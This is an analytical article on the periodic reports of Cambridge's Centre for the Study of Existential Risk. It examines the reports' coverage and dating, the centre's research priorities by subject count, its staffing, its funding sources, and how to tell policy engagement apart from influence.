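# The annual and periodic reports of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

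## The centre and the reports it publishes

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER, is a Cambridge University research centre. Its staff study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and look for ways to reduce them. They also work on global catastrophic risks, a broader class that includes very large worldwide harms that would not necessarily end humanity. Three people founded the centre in 2012: Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to CSER's *About us* page, they wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing humanity's long-term future. Rees told Physics Today (2026) that his worst fears are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the world's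 electricity and internet networks.

When the founders announced the centre in November 2012, it had no premises and no long-term funding. Its acting manager described the next nine months in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post for the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities had agreed to host CSER, and Tallinn had given it start-up money. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015.

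Since 2023 CSER has been part of the University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *Our Research* page lists CSER as one of three research centres, alongside the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (which CSER launched in 2016) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The current director is S.M. Amadae, whom the university described as new to the post in May 2026.

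CSER's reports from 2018 to 2020 name the same four research areas each time:

- Global Catastrophic Biological Risks, or biorisk for short: catastrophe from natural, accidental or deliberate biological causes
- Extreme Risks and the Global Environment
- Risks from Artificial Intelligence
- Managing Extreme Technological Risks

The last of these, Managing Extreme Technological Risks, is a little confusing because it names no particular hazard and is also the title of a project. CSER (2017) called it the centre's "main project" in April 2017, and the later reports use the phrase in both senses.

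### The series, issue by issue

CSER's "annual reports" are only loosely annual. The closest to a yearly report is CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which covers twelve months. A quarterly report followed in 2017. CSER's *Six Month Report Nov 2017* (2018), which runs to May 2018, was the first of several six-monthly reports, with later ones in October 2018 and spring 2019. In early 2020 CSER moved to four-month reports, including CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020). From May 2021 it replaced the interval in the title with the months covered, as in CSER (2022) for May to September 2021. Three more reports in that style covered the months to December 2021, March 2022 and August 2022.

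| Issue | Period covered | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the centre's establishment | About nine months from November 2012 | 2013 |
| Summer 2016 update | Twelve months to August 2016 | 2016 |
| Quarterly report, April 2017 | Winter break and Lent term, from December 2016 | 5 May 2017 |
| Six-month report | November 2017 to May 2018 | 2018 |
| Six-month report | May to October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
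| Six-month report | Five months from October 2018 | Spring 2019 |
| Six-month report (original untraced) | Unknown | September 2019 |
| Four-month report | About four months to early 2020 | 2020 (text written in February) |
| Report (original untraced) | January to May 2020 | 2020 |
| Four-month report | May to September 2020 | 2020 |
| Report | May to September 2021 | 11 January 2022 |
| Report | September to December 2021 | 13 December 2021 |
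| Report | January to March 2022 | 30 June 2022 |
| Report | April to August 2022 | Undated, probably autumn 2022 |

The table includes the two untraced issues because CSER mentioned each one in the report that followed it. The date in the final row is an inference. The April to August report is missing from both CSER's news list up to 28 September 2022 and the list that starts on 17 November, so it most likely appeared in the seven weeks between.

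That is the last known report. CSER's news items from November 2022 to May 2023 and from late July to the start of December 2023 include no successor. In 2026 the centre's website has a heading called "Termly report and Newsletter", but CSER files monthly newsletters under it. Cambridge has three terms a year, so a report every term would appear about as often as CSER's reports did in 2020.

A third-party catalogue lists a 2022 annual report by CSER, but no CSER document with that title can be found. A search does find the *2022 Annual Report* (2022) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a separate organisation that works on much the same subject. The cataloguer may have confused the two organisations or given the name to one of CSER's shorter reports from that year, but there is no way to tell. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes its work that year, its plans for the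 next and how much funding it was seeking. Unlike CSER, which never settled into yearly reporting, GCRI had posted similar summaries for each of the three previous years.

### How a report is built

The October 2018 report is a good example. It opens with CSER's explanation that it had just prepared a six-month report for its Management Board, which oversees the centre, and that this was "a public version of that Report". (The previous issue has the same sentence, but with "Management Committee" instead of "Management Board".) The public version went to supporters as well as to the centre's own site. The Effective Altruism Forum lists it under 30 November 2018, posted by Haydn Belfield, CSER's academic project manager.

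The text has eight headings:

1. Overview
2. Policy and Industry Engagement
3. Academic Engagement
4. Public Engagement
5. Recruitment and research team
6. Expert Workshops and Public Lectures
7. Upcoming activities
8. Publications

The overview gives the centre's aims, the date of the last board report and ten highlights. The next three sections list presentations to the UK Cabinet Office and to the chip designer Arm, academic visitors, radio and television appearances, and the numbers of newsletter subscribers and social media followers. Section five gives a short biography of each new staff member, visitor and affiliate. Section six lists workshops and lectures from July to October and usually names who led each one. The publications section includes abstracts as well as titles.

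Most entries describe something that happened and add a clause on why CSER thought it worthwhile. What happened is usually easy to check, but the added clause is the centre's own opinion of its work.

The seventh section, on upcoming activities, lets readers compare the plans in one report with the results in the next. In October 2018 CSER listed four books for "early 2019". By the following spring, it had launched one of them, *Extremes*, and listed the other three as due "this year", without noting the change. An art exhibition and a workshop on AI safety, both in the October plan, went ahead on schedule. The book delays are minor, but the reports contain no running account of which plans CSER met, missed or dropped, so readers have to compile one themselves.

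The board may have seen more than the public did. The public text of October 2018 has no budget, and its overview lists "Continued success in fundraising" as a highlight without giving a figure. It also contains nothing on rejected grant applications, difficulties with staff or risks to the centre itself, which a supervising board would ordinarily want to hear about. CSER did not say what, if anything, it removed. The two versions may have been nearly identical, and the board may have got its financial information some other way. The summer 2016 update shows that the centre could be franker in public. In it, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director, gave the month in which the existing grants would run out and apologised for having communicated poorly with the effective altruism community over the past year.

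The board was also close to the work it oversaw. CSER's spring 2019 report named the economist Partha Dasgupta as its chair. He was the author of one of the four forthcoming books in the October 2018 report and the editor of another, so the chair was reading partly about his own projects.

The 2020 reports no longer open with the sentence about the board, so it is unclear whether they began as board papers. For two of the last four issues, covering May to September 2021 and January to March 2022, CSER's web page has only five highlights and a link to the full PDF.

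### Newsletters, accounts and evaluations

CSER has also sent out newsletters for most of its existence. The 2013 plan was to send one every three months, and by 2018 they were monthly. They cover recent news, not all of it about CSER. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Newsletter June 2020* (2020) has a paragraph on a front-page story in *The Economist* that featured the centre's research, but it also has a notice of a study of pandemic measures led by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSER's report on May to September 2020 gives the *Economist* story half a line under media coverage, and the rest of the report is about what CSER's own people did. The newsletter often has more detail on a single event, but the report is more useful for seeing several months together.

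None of CSER's periodic reports contains audited accounts, which set out income, spending and balances for a financial year and have been checked by an outside auditor. A centre inside a university would not normally publish its own accounts.

An outside evaluation is different again, since it needs a judge who is independent of the centre. The University of Cambridge credits CSER with a significant effect on UK and international policy on its *Existential risk* page, but CSER is the University's own centre, so this is not an independent judgement. The closest thing to external assessment in CSER's news is an item of 13 May 2022 on REF2021, the national exercise in which expert panels grade research at British universities. The item announced the success of Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy and its Department of History and Philosophy of Science, but a department's grade is weak evidence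 about one interdisciplinary centre.

### Gaps, overlaps and dates

The series has large gaps. The table lists no reports covering the time between the 2013 update and the twelve months covered by the summer 2016 update, or most of the summer and autumn of 2017. The longest later gap runs from October 2020 to April 2021. CSER's news items for January and February 2021 include monthly lists of new publications, which fill a small part of this gap, but no periodic report appears in those items or in the ones from late February to August. Going by the issues that can be traced, 2018 is the only calendar year that the reports cover in full.

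The issues also cover periods of different lengths, and their labels are not always accurate. The spring 2019 "six month" report covers about five months of work. CSER introduced the highlights for May to September 2021, a five-month period, as those of "the last three months", and used the same phrase for September to December, probably because nobody had updated a template. The text of the 2020 report gives its period as May to September, but its web address has June to September, which would fit the "four month" title better. If the text is right, May 2020 falls in two reports, because the untraced issue before it ran from January to May.

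Two reports cover September 2021. CSER counted twelve papers for May to September and ten for September to December, and the total for the eight months is 22 only if no September paper was counted twice. Both sets of highlights include "future foods" among their topics, but they do not show whether this is one paper or two.

The reports also don't always appear in the order of the periods they cover. CSER's news list dates the September to December 2021 report to 13 December 2021 and the May to September report to 11 January 2022, more than three months after its period ended. These are the dates of posting on the website, and CSER may have circulated the earlier report sooner. The December report was posted more than two weeks before its period ended, and the next one starts in January. A report can also include events from outside its period. The report on May to October 2018, for example,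 mentions a visit to Geneva in November. Occasionally a date is wrong. The spring 2019 report places a parliamentary event on pandemics in November 2019, which was still months away, so CSER must have meant November 2018.

The reports give figures for periods of different lengths, so even simple ones are hard to compare from one issue to the next. CSER reported 53,726 website visitors since August 2017 in its October 2018 report, then 14,000 over 90 days in spring 2019. Only the two traceable 2020 reports use the same period, two months, and the number of visitors fell between them from 12,202 to 9,347, a drop of nearly a quarter. The later report introduced its figures, including the lower website count, with the line "We're reaching more and more people with our research". Newsletter subscribers and Twitter followers did increase between the two reports.

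## Research priorities in the reports

A research priority is a subject to which a centre deliberately gives more money and staff time than it gives to others. CSER's reports contain three indirect signs of its priorities: the subjects it says it studies, those it publishes on, and those for which it hires people or holds workshops. The reports don't break down spending or working hours by subject, which would be the best evidence.

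The stated research areas are the least informative guide to CSER's priorities. They stayed the same from 2018 to 2020, CSER did not rank them, and the list is incomplete. CSER (2020) named the usual four areas but later introduced a new researcher as joining its "Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk research area". The work is easier to follow over time if it is divided more simply into AI, biorisk, environmental risk, and general work on catastrophic risk, which includes ethics, methods, governance and the study of how societies collapse.

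### Publications, workshops and hires to 2020

In the winter of 2016–17 the centre held workshops on AI, biorisk, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and decision theory (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty). The papers it mentioned from those months covered geoengineering, biosecurity, the classification of catastrophic risks, problems with how science is organised, and decision theory, but not AI.

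Of the seven papers in the spring issue of CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), three are about AI, one is about climate and three are general. CSER's two new postdoctoral researchers were Ellen Quigley, who works on climate and biodiversity risks through the choices of large investors, and Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI ethics and policy. Most of the workshops were on AI, including one at a major AI conference that featured more than 20 papers on AI safety.

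The table of issues above marks the September 2019 report as untraced, but a copy survives on the Effective Altruism Forum. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* (2019) covers April to September, so the series covers all of 2019 as well as 2018. Three of the report's seven papers are about AI, and the other four, including a book review, are about climate or the environment. At least four of the ten workshops were on AI and two were on biosecurity. However, none of the five new posts was for AI, which on its own would have suggested that CSER was losing interest in the subject. Three of the posts were for global justice and governance, population and environmental risk, and responsible innovation, and the other two were for part-time assistants on responsible investment.

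The mix changed again in the early 2020 report, where only one of the six papers was about AI. Four were general, including a mathematical model of the decline of the Western Roman Empire, and the last was about household debt after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Three of the four recruits CSER announced were for a new project, A Science of Global Risk, and one was for AI.

By September 2020 AI was again the leading topic. CSER gave abstracts of eight journal articles, four on AI, two on the environment, one on biorisk and one general. Of the six researchers it welcomed, three worked mainly or partly on AI, two on biological risks and one on global justice, and none was hired for environmental work. The previous issue had already listed one of the six, John Burden, as a recruit months before he started, so adding up the hires from each issue would count him twice.

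Over these four issues, AI papers made up three of seven, three of seven, one of six and four of eight. The numbers are so small that the dip in the third could easily be due to when journals happened to publish.

### A count of 32 publications

In three of the last four issues, CSER gave the subject of each publication in a short phrase, which allows a larger count. These issues cover May to September 2021, September to December 2021, and April to August 2022. The ten items in the 2022 issue were seven papers, two preprints and a comment piece.

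The sorting rule is that each item counts once, under the thing whose effects or control it studies. "Environment" includes food supply and natural hazards, and anything not tied to a particular hazard is general. The 32 items then fall out as follows:

- AI: benchmarks, government monitoring, regulation, adoption in Indian agriculture; competition law, generality, trustworthy development, transformative potential; cooperation between machine-learning agents, clinical uses, performance metrics, military uses
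- Environment: future foods, volcanic risk, high-end warming in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); future foods again, geoengineering; the IPCC's research agenda, catastrophic climate change, digital twins for sustainability, huge eruptions
- Biorisk: COVID-19 and conflict; COVID-19's impact on research, zoonosis (disease that passes from animals to people); the politics of the life sciences
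- General: language barriers in science, state collapse, population ethics, the ethics of separating humanity from the biosphere; indigenous peoples in international law, urban resilience; the science of existential risk

| Subject | May–Sept 2021 | Sept–Dec 2021 | April–Aug 2022 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 (33%) | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 12 (38%) |
| Environment | 3 (25%) | 2 (20%) | 4 (40%) | 9 (28%) |
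| Biorisk | 1 (8%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 4 (13%) |
| General | 4 (33%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 7 (22%) |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 10 | 32 |

AI has four items in every period. Environmental work reaches four only in the last period, and it has far fewer in the autumn of 2021.

AI's lead of three over the whole set depends on how a few papers are classified, though. The paper on Indian agriculture counts as AI because it studies the adoption of AI, but it could reasonably go with food supply, which would make the totals 11 for AI and 10 for the environment. *Why shouldn't we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?* (2021) is also hard to classify. It asks whether it would be morally desirable for large civilisations to use technology to live apart from the rest of nature, which is an ethical question about the environment. Moving that paper and the one on urban resilience to the environment as well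 would put the environment ahead by 12 to 11.

The two volcano items could be classed as general rather than environmental, which would reduce the environment count to seven. An eruption is a natural hazard, but the damage that interested CSER's researchers comes largely through trade and infrastructure. *Global systemic risk*, a CSER web page on one of the centre's newer themes, presents its earlier volcano research as a contribution to the study of systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from the connections between parts of a system.

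Then there is the possible double count of future foods. CSER announced the paper "Future Foods For Risk-Resilient Diets" on 13 May 2021, inside the first period. According to CSER's *Future Foods For Risk-Resilient Diets*, conventional farming is unavoidably exposed to catastrophic risks, and part of the answer is to grow foods such as algae, insect larvae and fungal protein in controlled environments. If CSER listed the same paper again in the next issue, the total is 31. (The two volcano items, by contrast, are certainly separate works, published a year apart.)

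The environment accounts for 5 of 31 items under the least favourable sorting choices, with digital twins (computer models kept up to date with data from a real system) counted as AI, and 12 of 32 under the most favourable. The count for AI varies only from 11 to 13. The steady output on AI is therefore a fairly solid result, but the environment's rank relative to AI and general work depends on how the items are sorted.

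This count probably understates CSER's work on biorisk, because much of that work is published as reports. The count omits the January to March 2022 issue because that issue lists papers and reports together. Three of the issue's nine subjects are about biorisk (public health, future threats to global health, and biosafety), and only two are about AI. Including all nine raises biorisk's share of the total from 13% to 17%. Reports also slightly outnumber papers on CSER's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* page, which lists eight reports, seven papers and one video.

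### What some of the work found

A count gives every item the same weight, although the items can be very different kinds of work. The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a bibliography of research on existential risk that is updated monthly. A systematic review tries to find all the relevant studies on a question, so someone has to screen a great many titles and abstracts. Gorm Shackelford and colleagues divided this work among many people and automated part of it with machine learning. In the first ten months, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts. The team cautioned that these methods still had several problems to overcome before reviewers could use them in full systematic reviews.

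According to CSER's review of that winter's publications, its researchers Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox soon used the bibliography to examine how people estimate the probability of existential hazards. They concluded that no single method is best. In an unusually direct criticism of the centre's own community, they also found that researchers in the field often repeat figures from poor applications of each method when better ones exist.

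The 2020 bioengineering horizon scan was an organised attempt to spot developments before they become important. Luke Kemp led the workshop in October 2019, three years after an earlier CSER workshop of the same kind, with a larger and more international group of 38 participants. They settled on 20 issues, including the regulation of genomic data, malicious uses of neurochemicals, and agricultural gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Not all of the 20 are dangers, since the list also includes crops for changing climates, which could make a food crisis less likely.

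The two best-known publications of summer 2022 mainly argue about what others should study or prepare for. In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including worldwide collapse and human extinction, though they did not forecast either. They proposed a research agenda with four questions: whether climate change could drive mass extinctions, how it could cause mass death and illness, how vulnerable societies are to chains of crises such as war and financial failure, and how to combine the evidence into a single assessment of catastrophe.

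"Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare", by Michael Cassidy and CSER's Lara Mani, is the comment piece in the 2022 list. It cited ice-core evidence that the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more this century is about one in six. The last was Tambora in 1815. It argued that governments spend far less on preparing for such an eruption than on defending the planet from asteroids, and called for better monitoring and planning. The 2021 volcano paper argued that smaller eruptions could also cause a global catastrophe if they struck a "pinch point" where critical infrastructure is concentrated.

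### From output to priority

Mani's case shows why a centre's output is an uncertain guide to what it has decided to prioritise. CSER hired her to research how best to communicate global risk, not to study eruptions, and she started in January 2020 under the general Science of Global Risk project. But her doctorate had involved developing video games to teach people about volcanic risk in the Eastern Caribbean, and she went on to co-write both volcano publications, which are two of the nine environmental items in the count.

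One productive researcher can also change the balance of topics in an issue. Shahar Avin wrote or co-wrote three of the seven papers in the spring 2019 report, two of them on AI. Without his papers, the issue would have one AI paper instead of three. Beard wrote another two, so two people and their co-authors produced five of the seven papers.

Paper counts also lag behind decisions about research, so a count from 2021 or 2022 partly reflects decisions made in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 horizon-scanning workshop produced a paper within a year, which is quick. Matthijs Maas had joined by September 2020 to work on governing dangerous technologies, including military AI, but "Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk" appeared on CSER's news list only in May 2022. The effects of the 2020 biorisk hires appeared later still, and are clearer in the centre's themes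 than in the paper count. Freya Jephcott came to study "unseen epidemics" and Tom Hobson to study the militarisation of biology, and CSER's description of its biorisk research now includes outbreaks of unknown origin and military biotechnology.

Not all of those decisions were CSER's own. Maas wrote in the comments on his *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work (EAB talk)* that funders often support particular themes or risks.

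These problems weaken the evidence that AI is a priority less than the evidence for the other subjects, because AI recurs in the papers, workshops and hires of several years and doesn't depend on any one person. For biorisk, the hires, workshops and reports are better evidence than the papers. Environmental risk is harder to judge. CSER created posts on environmental risk and responsible investment in 2019 but had no environmental specialists in its 2020 intake, then published a lot on environmental risk in 2021 and 2022.

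### Themes in 2025 and 2026

CSER has kept most of its old subjects but changed how it groups them. A copy of its homepage that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March 2026 lists four recent publications, and the file names of the pictures beside them appear to be theme labels: Biorisk, Environment, System and AI. The first three of the older areas have obvious successors among these labels, but Managing Extreme Technological Risks does not. Systemic risk seems to have taken over some of its role in grouping work that covers several hazards. CSER's reason for the newer systemic risk theme is that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although a shock in one area can spread to others.

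The four publications, all from February and March 2026, are:

- "A Labour of Harm", on AI and the acquisition of biological weapons (Biorisk)
- a simulation of how people move during a volcanic eruption (Environment)
- a review of what happens to "tipping elements", parts of the Earth system that can change abruptly, if warming overshoots 1.5 °C (System)
- a horizon scan of 14 issues in AI and higher education (AI)

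Four items are far too few to calculate each topic's share, but the volcano research and the horizon scans have clearly continued. The climate review would count as environmental under the rule used for 2021 and 2022, but CSER appears to file it under systemic risk. A future count based on the centre's own labels would therefore show a fall in environmental work even if its researchers were writing the same kinds of papers as before.

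AI has also spread into the other themes. Research on AI already extended to agriculture and competition law in 2021, but "A Labour of Harm" links AI to one of the centre's other main hazards, as do recent job advertisements. In May 2025, CSER advertised for a research associate to study how AI could deliberately or accidentally affect biosecurity risk, and why some advances had caused more concern than others (*Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2025). It also advertised for a part-time assistant to its director, Amadae, to cover AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risk, along with nuclear war and security.

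Nuclear weapons were not one of the centre's four stated areas from 2018 to 2020, but the September 2019 report lists an essay by Avin and Amadae on how AI could raise nuclear risk indirectly, through systems outside the weapons' command and control. In February 2026 the centre's news included an open online course on nuclear weapons. Amadae is now the director, so the subject may get more of the centre's time than it did before.

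## Staff and funding

CSER had no postdoctoral researchers until 2015 because it had no grant to pay them. In January 2013 it made its first big grant application, to the European Research Council, a large public funder of academic research. The grant would have paid for five years of research on a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed the first two rounds, but the council rejected it in the last one. In one notice, CSER said the bid had been "highly ranked" and thanked new sponsors for supporting workshops, grant-writing, networking and media work over the coming year. The centre then had enough money to organise research but not to do much of it.

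CSER counted one researcher in September 2015 and eight in August 2016, when it was still looking for an administrator and a project manager. The update that gives the figure of eight names only seven researchers, besides Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The count may include Tatsuya Amano, who was due to start in September.

### Who counts as staff

The reports' recruitment sections are a poor guide to the centre's size because they mix several kinds of arrival and give no total. In October 2018 CSER announced five appointments: an administrator, a senior research associate to manage the academic programme, and three postdoctoral researchers, one of them expected to stay only about a year. (The report's overview lists only two postdocs.) It also announced a visiting researcher and five research affiliates, who work with the centre but are not on its staff. Two of the affiliates, Amano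 and Adrian Currie, were CSER researchers who were leaving or had just left. The others were an exhibition curator and two students based elsewhere. The section therefore covers eleven arrivals, but on this evidence the staff grew by about three.

The next report, CSER (2019), lists seven new people but shows even less growth in staff. Both postdocs were shared with other centres. Cambridge's business school partly funded Ellen Quigley's work through its Centre for Endowment Asset Management, and Jess Whittlestone was also a postdoc at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The other five were visitors, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who would be at CSER for about a day a week. The four "new team members" announced in CSER (2020) included John Burden, who had yet to start, and a part-time assistant to Martin Rees.

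A team page from CSER gives a fuller picture. It is undated but must come from between July 2023 and March 2025, because it has Matthew Connelly as director and his successor, S.M. Amadae, as an affiliate. The headcount depends heavily on who is included:

| People counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Research staff, excluding the director | 10 |
| All listed staff except two with roles at the wider institute | 16 |
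| Everyone under "Full-time Staff" | 18 |
| Staff and current research affiliates | 44 |
| The same, plus former staff who are now affiliates | 64 |

The larger totals measure the centre's network rather than its workforce. The figure of ten is the best comparison with the eight researchers of 2016. On that measure the centre had grown very little in seven or eight years, although it may have been bigger in between. Most of the increase since 2016 was in management and administration, which accounted for seven of the 18 staff.

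The Centre's staff had changed much more in membership than in size. Of the seven researchers named in 2016, only Shahar Avin and SJ Beard were still on the staff. Of the nine introduced by name in the October 2018, spring 2019 and early 2020 reports, only Lara Mani remained.

### Grants and gifts

The grant described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* probably made the first round of hiring possible. It provided $2,744,668, or about $915,000 a year, from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. Price directed the project. His team was to start with a rough model of what studying and managing extreme technological risks would require, put parts of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked. CSER warned in 2016 that without new money its overall funding would end in September 2018, the same month as this grant.

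The next large commitment was a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes announced in *Fundraising Success*. The grant, matching money from philanthropists and foundations, and other new and renewed grants would support research from 2019 to 2024. They called this the shift from a "start-up" research group to an established one and thanked ten funders by name, but gave no amounts. At the same time, Rhodes became executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took charge of a joint programme on AI.

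Templeton also paid for a second project, which Rees led from December 2019 to November 2022, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, lists a $1,000,000 grant in *University of Cambridge* (2023). According to the grant's summary, the institute's support over the previous year enabled CSER to fund its next director for a full five years, and CSER could not have recruited one otherwise. The summary also covers research, conferences and advice to governments, so it is unclear how much of the grant was for the director's post.

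Unlike the earlier gifts, the newest is an endowment, a sum that the university invests so that the returns can pay for something indefinitely. It comes from the software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg and funds a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk within CSER. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* confirms the gift and calls the endowment "multi-million-dollar", and the university's *Spotlight on cultivation* gives a shorter account. Neither states an exact sum or names anyone appointed to the chair. Rees called the donation a step towards making CSER "a permanent feature of the University", which suggests that he didn't yet consider it permanent.

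| Funder | Amount | Period or date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | Managing extreme technological risk |
| Isaac Newton Trust | Not announced | Five years, within 2019–2024 | CSER's research programmes |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Untraced | December 2019 to November 2022 | A Science of Global Risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $200,000 | Total by June 2022 | Untraced |
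| Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | Published July 2023 | The centre's work, including its director's post |
| Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar" | Permanent | Professorship of Global Risk |

The three usable figures total a little over $3.9 million. This is the minimum CSER has received, and it is not a sound basis for estimating an annual budget.

### Restricted grants and fixed-term posts

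A recipient may spend a restricted grant only on the project or post for which the funder gave it. Most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, so in 2016 it was hiring researchers while short of people to run the centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted unrestricted money partly for things that couldn't wait for a grant application, such as a timely workshop or a promising doctoral student. He also wanted to commit some of it in advance to joint projects, which can make a grant easier to win.

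Funding restrictions also affect which researchers a centre employs. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2016 that the first successful grants had been heavy on philosophy and social science, partly because of who was leading the centre. He expected later grants to allow more hiring from the sciences and technology.

A university centre funded by time-limited grants mostly offers fixed-term posts, since it can't promise a salary after the grant ends. In 2026, for example, CSER advertised a research post on environmental risk funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment. Interviews were planned for September 2026 and the funding lasts until 30 September 2028, so the appointment can last about two years at most. In that time, the researcher is expected to publish, organise workshops and develop their own research agenda, and will presumably also have to look for another job.

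Some staff stay on after their grant ends. Mani came to CSER for the second Templeton project and was still there after it finished. Others leave before they have to, for more secure or more prestigious jobs. Currie went to a lectureship at Exeter and Amano to a fellowship in Australia. Price had expected most of the postdocs to return to careers in their original disciplines, and hoped they would take an interest in existential risk with them. High turnover is therefore partly what the founders intended, but the centre still has to keep replacing people who have learned the field.

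### What the reports disclose about money

The summer 2016 update and the reports of October 2018, spring 2019 and early 2020 give no total for CSER's income, spending or reserves, and none has been found in any other issue. The 2016 update is the most informative, because a donor could work out from it that the centre had about two years of funding left.

The October 2018 report, published just after that money was due to run out, mentioned "continued success in fundraising" without naming a funder or a period. CSER also announced that Luke Kemp would work on the Managing Extreme Technological Risks project, although the listed term of Templeton's grant for it had already ended. Templeton may have extended the grant, or another funder may have taken over.

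The early 2020 report gives more detail on individual posts. CSER named the Templeton project that was paying for three of its recruits, and gave August 2024 as the end date of a grant for up to four more. These details show which jobs depended on which funding, but not whether the centre as a whole was growing or had reserves if a grant was not renewed.

### The Larks review

It is hard to judge whether a centre produces much for its money without knowing its budget. The writer Larks tried to make this judgement for donors in a series of reviews of AI safety organisations. In one of the earlier reviews, Larks singled out the productivity of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, given that its budget differed from CSER's by a factor of about ten.

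The 2018 review aimed to compare each organisation's output that year with its budget. Larks counted papers rather than outreach, because papers are easier to measure, and concentrated on AI. Larks acknowledged that this was a particular problem for organisations like CSER that do a lot of other work. Larks judged CSER's output fairly mildly, saying that it had published more in 2018 than in previous years, possibly because earlier work was only then coming out.

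Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then executive director, agreed about the delay. Most of the postdocs had started only in mid-2016. They began finishing papers during 2017, and most of those then went to peer-reviewed journals. He had also spent a lot of his time setting up the Leverhulme Centre. He thought 2018 was a better guide to CSER's normal rate of output and predicted that output would be higher still in 2019. In a separate reply, he listed 14 publications by CSER researchers that the review had left out. He labelled only two of them as being about AI, so most were probably left out because they fell outside the review's scope.

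His explanation of the delay is convincing, and it points to a difficulty with three-year grants. Researchers who arrived in mid-2016 had published little until the Templeton money was nearly gone, which is when a centre most needs results to show its next funder.

The prediction for 2019 looks weaker. CSER reported 12 papers for the six months to October 2018, or two a month, but only 20 in the next three issues, which cover about 15 months, or about 1.3 a month. The comparison is rough, because CSER did not explain which co-authored papers it counted and the totals exclude policy reports, but the reports show no sign of the increase he expected.

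### Directors, teaching and posts since 2023

Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, took over as director in July 2023 from Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, who stayed at the centre to focus on AI governance and safety. From 2009 to 2013, Connelly had run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, according to CSER (2023).

The directorship had five years of funding, but Connelly did not serve the full term. Amadae joined as director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, so Connelly served for 20 months at most. It is unclear whether the rest of the money went to Amadae's post. Amadae is a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki, and her profile still describes her as tenured there.

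The first students started CSER's one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, in October 2025. It covers AI, geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster risk, and draws on subjects from geography to philosophy. The course needs lecturers every year, and its fees could in principle give CSER a steadier income than grants do, though Cambridge has not published how it divides the fees.

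So far the teaching jobs are fixed-term too. Early in 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor to teach on the course and do research at CSER. The post was funded for three years "in the first instance". In July the university advertised a fixed-term teaching post at £35,608 to £46,049 a year (University of Cambridge, *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2026).

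Some people's roles have changed. Charlotte Hammer was an affiliate on the old team page, but *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), now gives her as an assistant professor in global risk and resilience. Beard has moved from staff to affiliate of the wider institute, according to Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*. Alexandru Marcoci was listed as an alumnus on the old page, but in April 2026 CSER (2026) was recruiting a researcher to work with him on Evidence Exchange, a programme funded by the national research agency UKRI to give public and civil servants easier access to research.

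The centre's current size is less clear than its size two or three years ago. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists 53 people in 2026, including Avin as an assistant research professor, but that total covers all three of the institute's centres, so it can't be compared with the earlier 18.

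## Policy engagement and the evidence of influence

Policy engagement is contact with policymakers, such as a meeting, a briefing or a written submission. Uptake is a visible response to that contact, such as a committee citing advice or adopting part of it. Policy influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the engagement.

Engagement, uptake and influence need progressively stronger evidence. A copy of the submission is enough to show engagement, but uptake needs a document from the body that received the advice. Influence is much harder to show, because it depends on what that body would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe. Good evidence would be a draft that changes after the advice arrives, or an account by someone who took part in the decision and has no stake in CSER's reputation.

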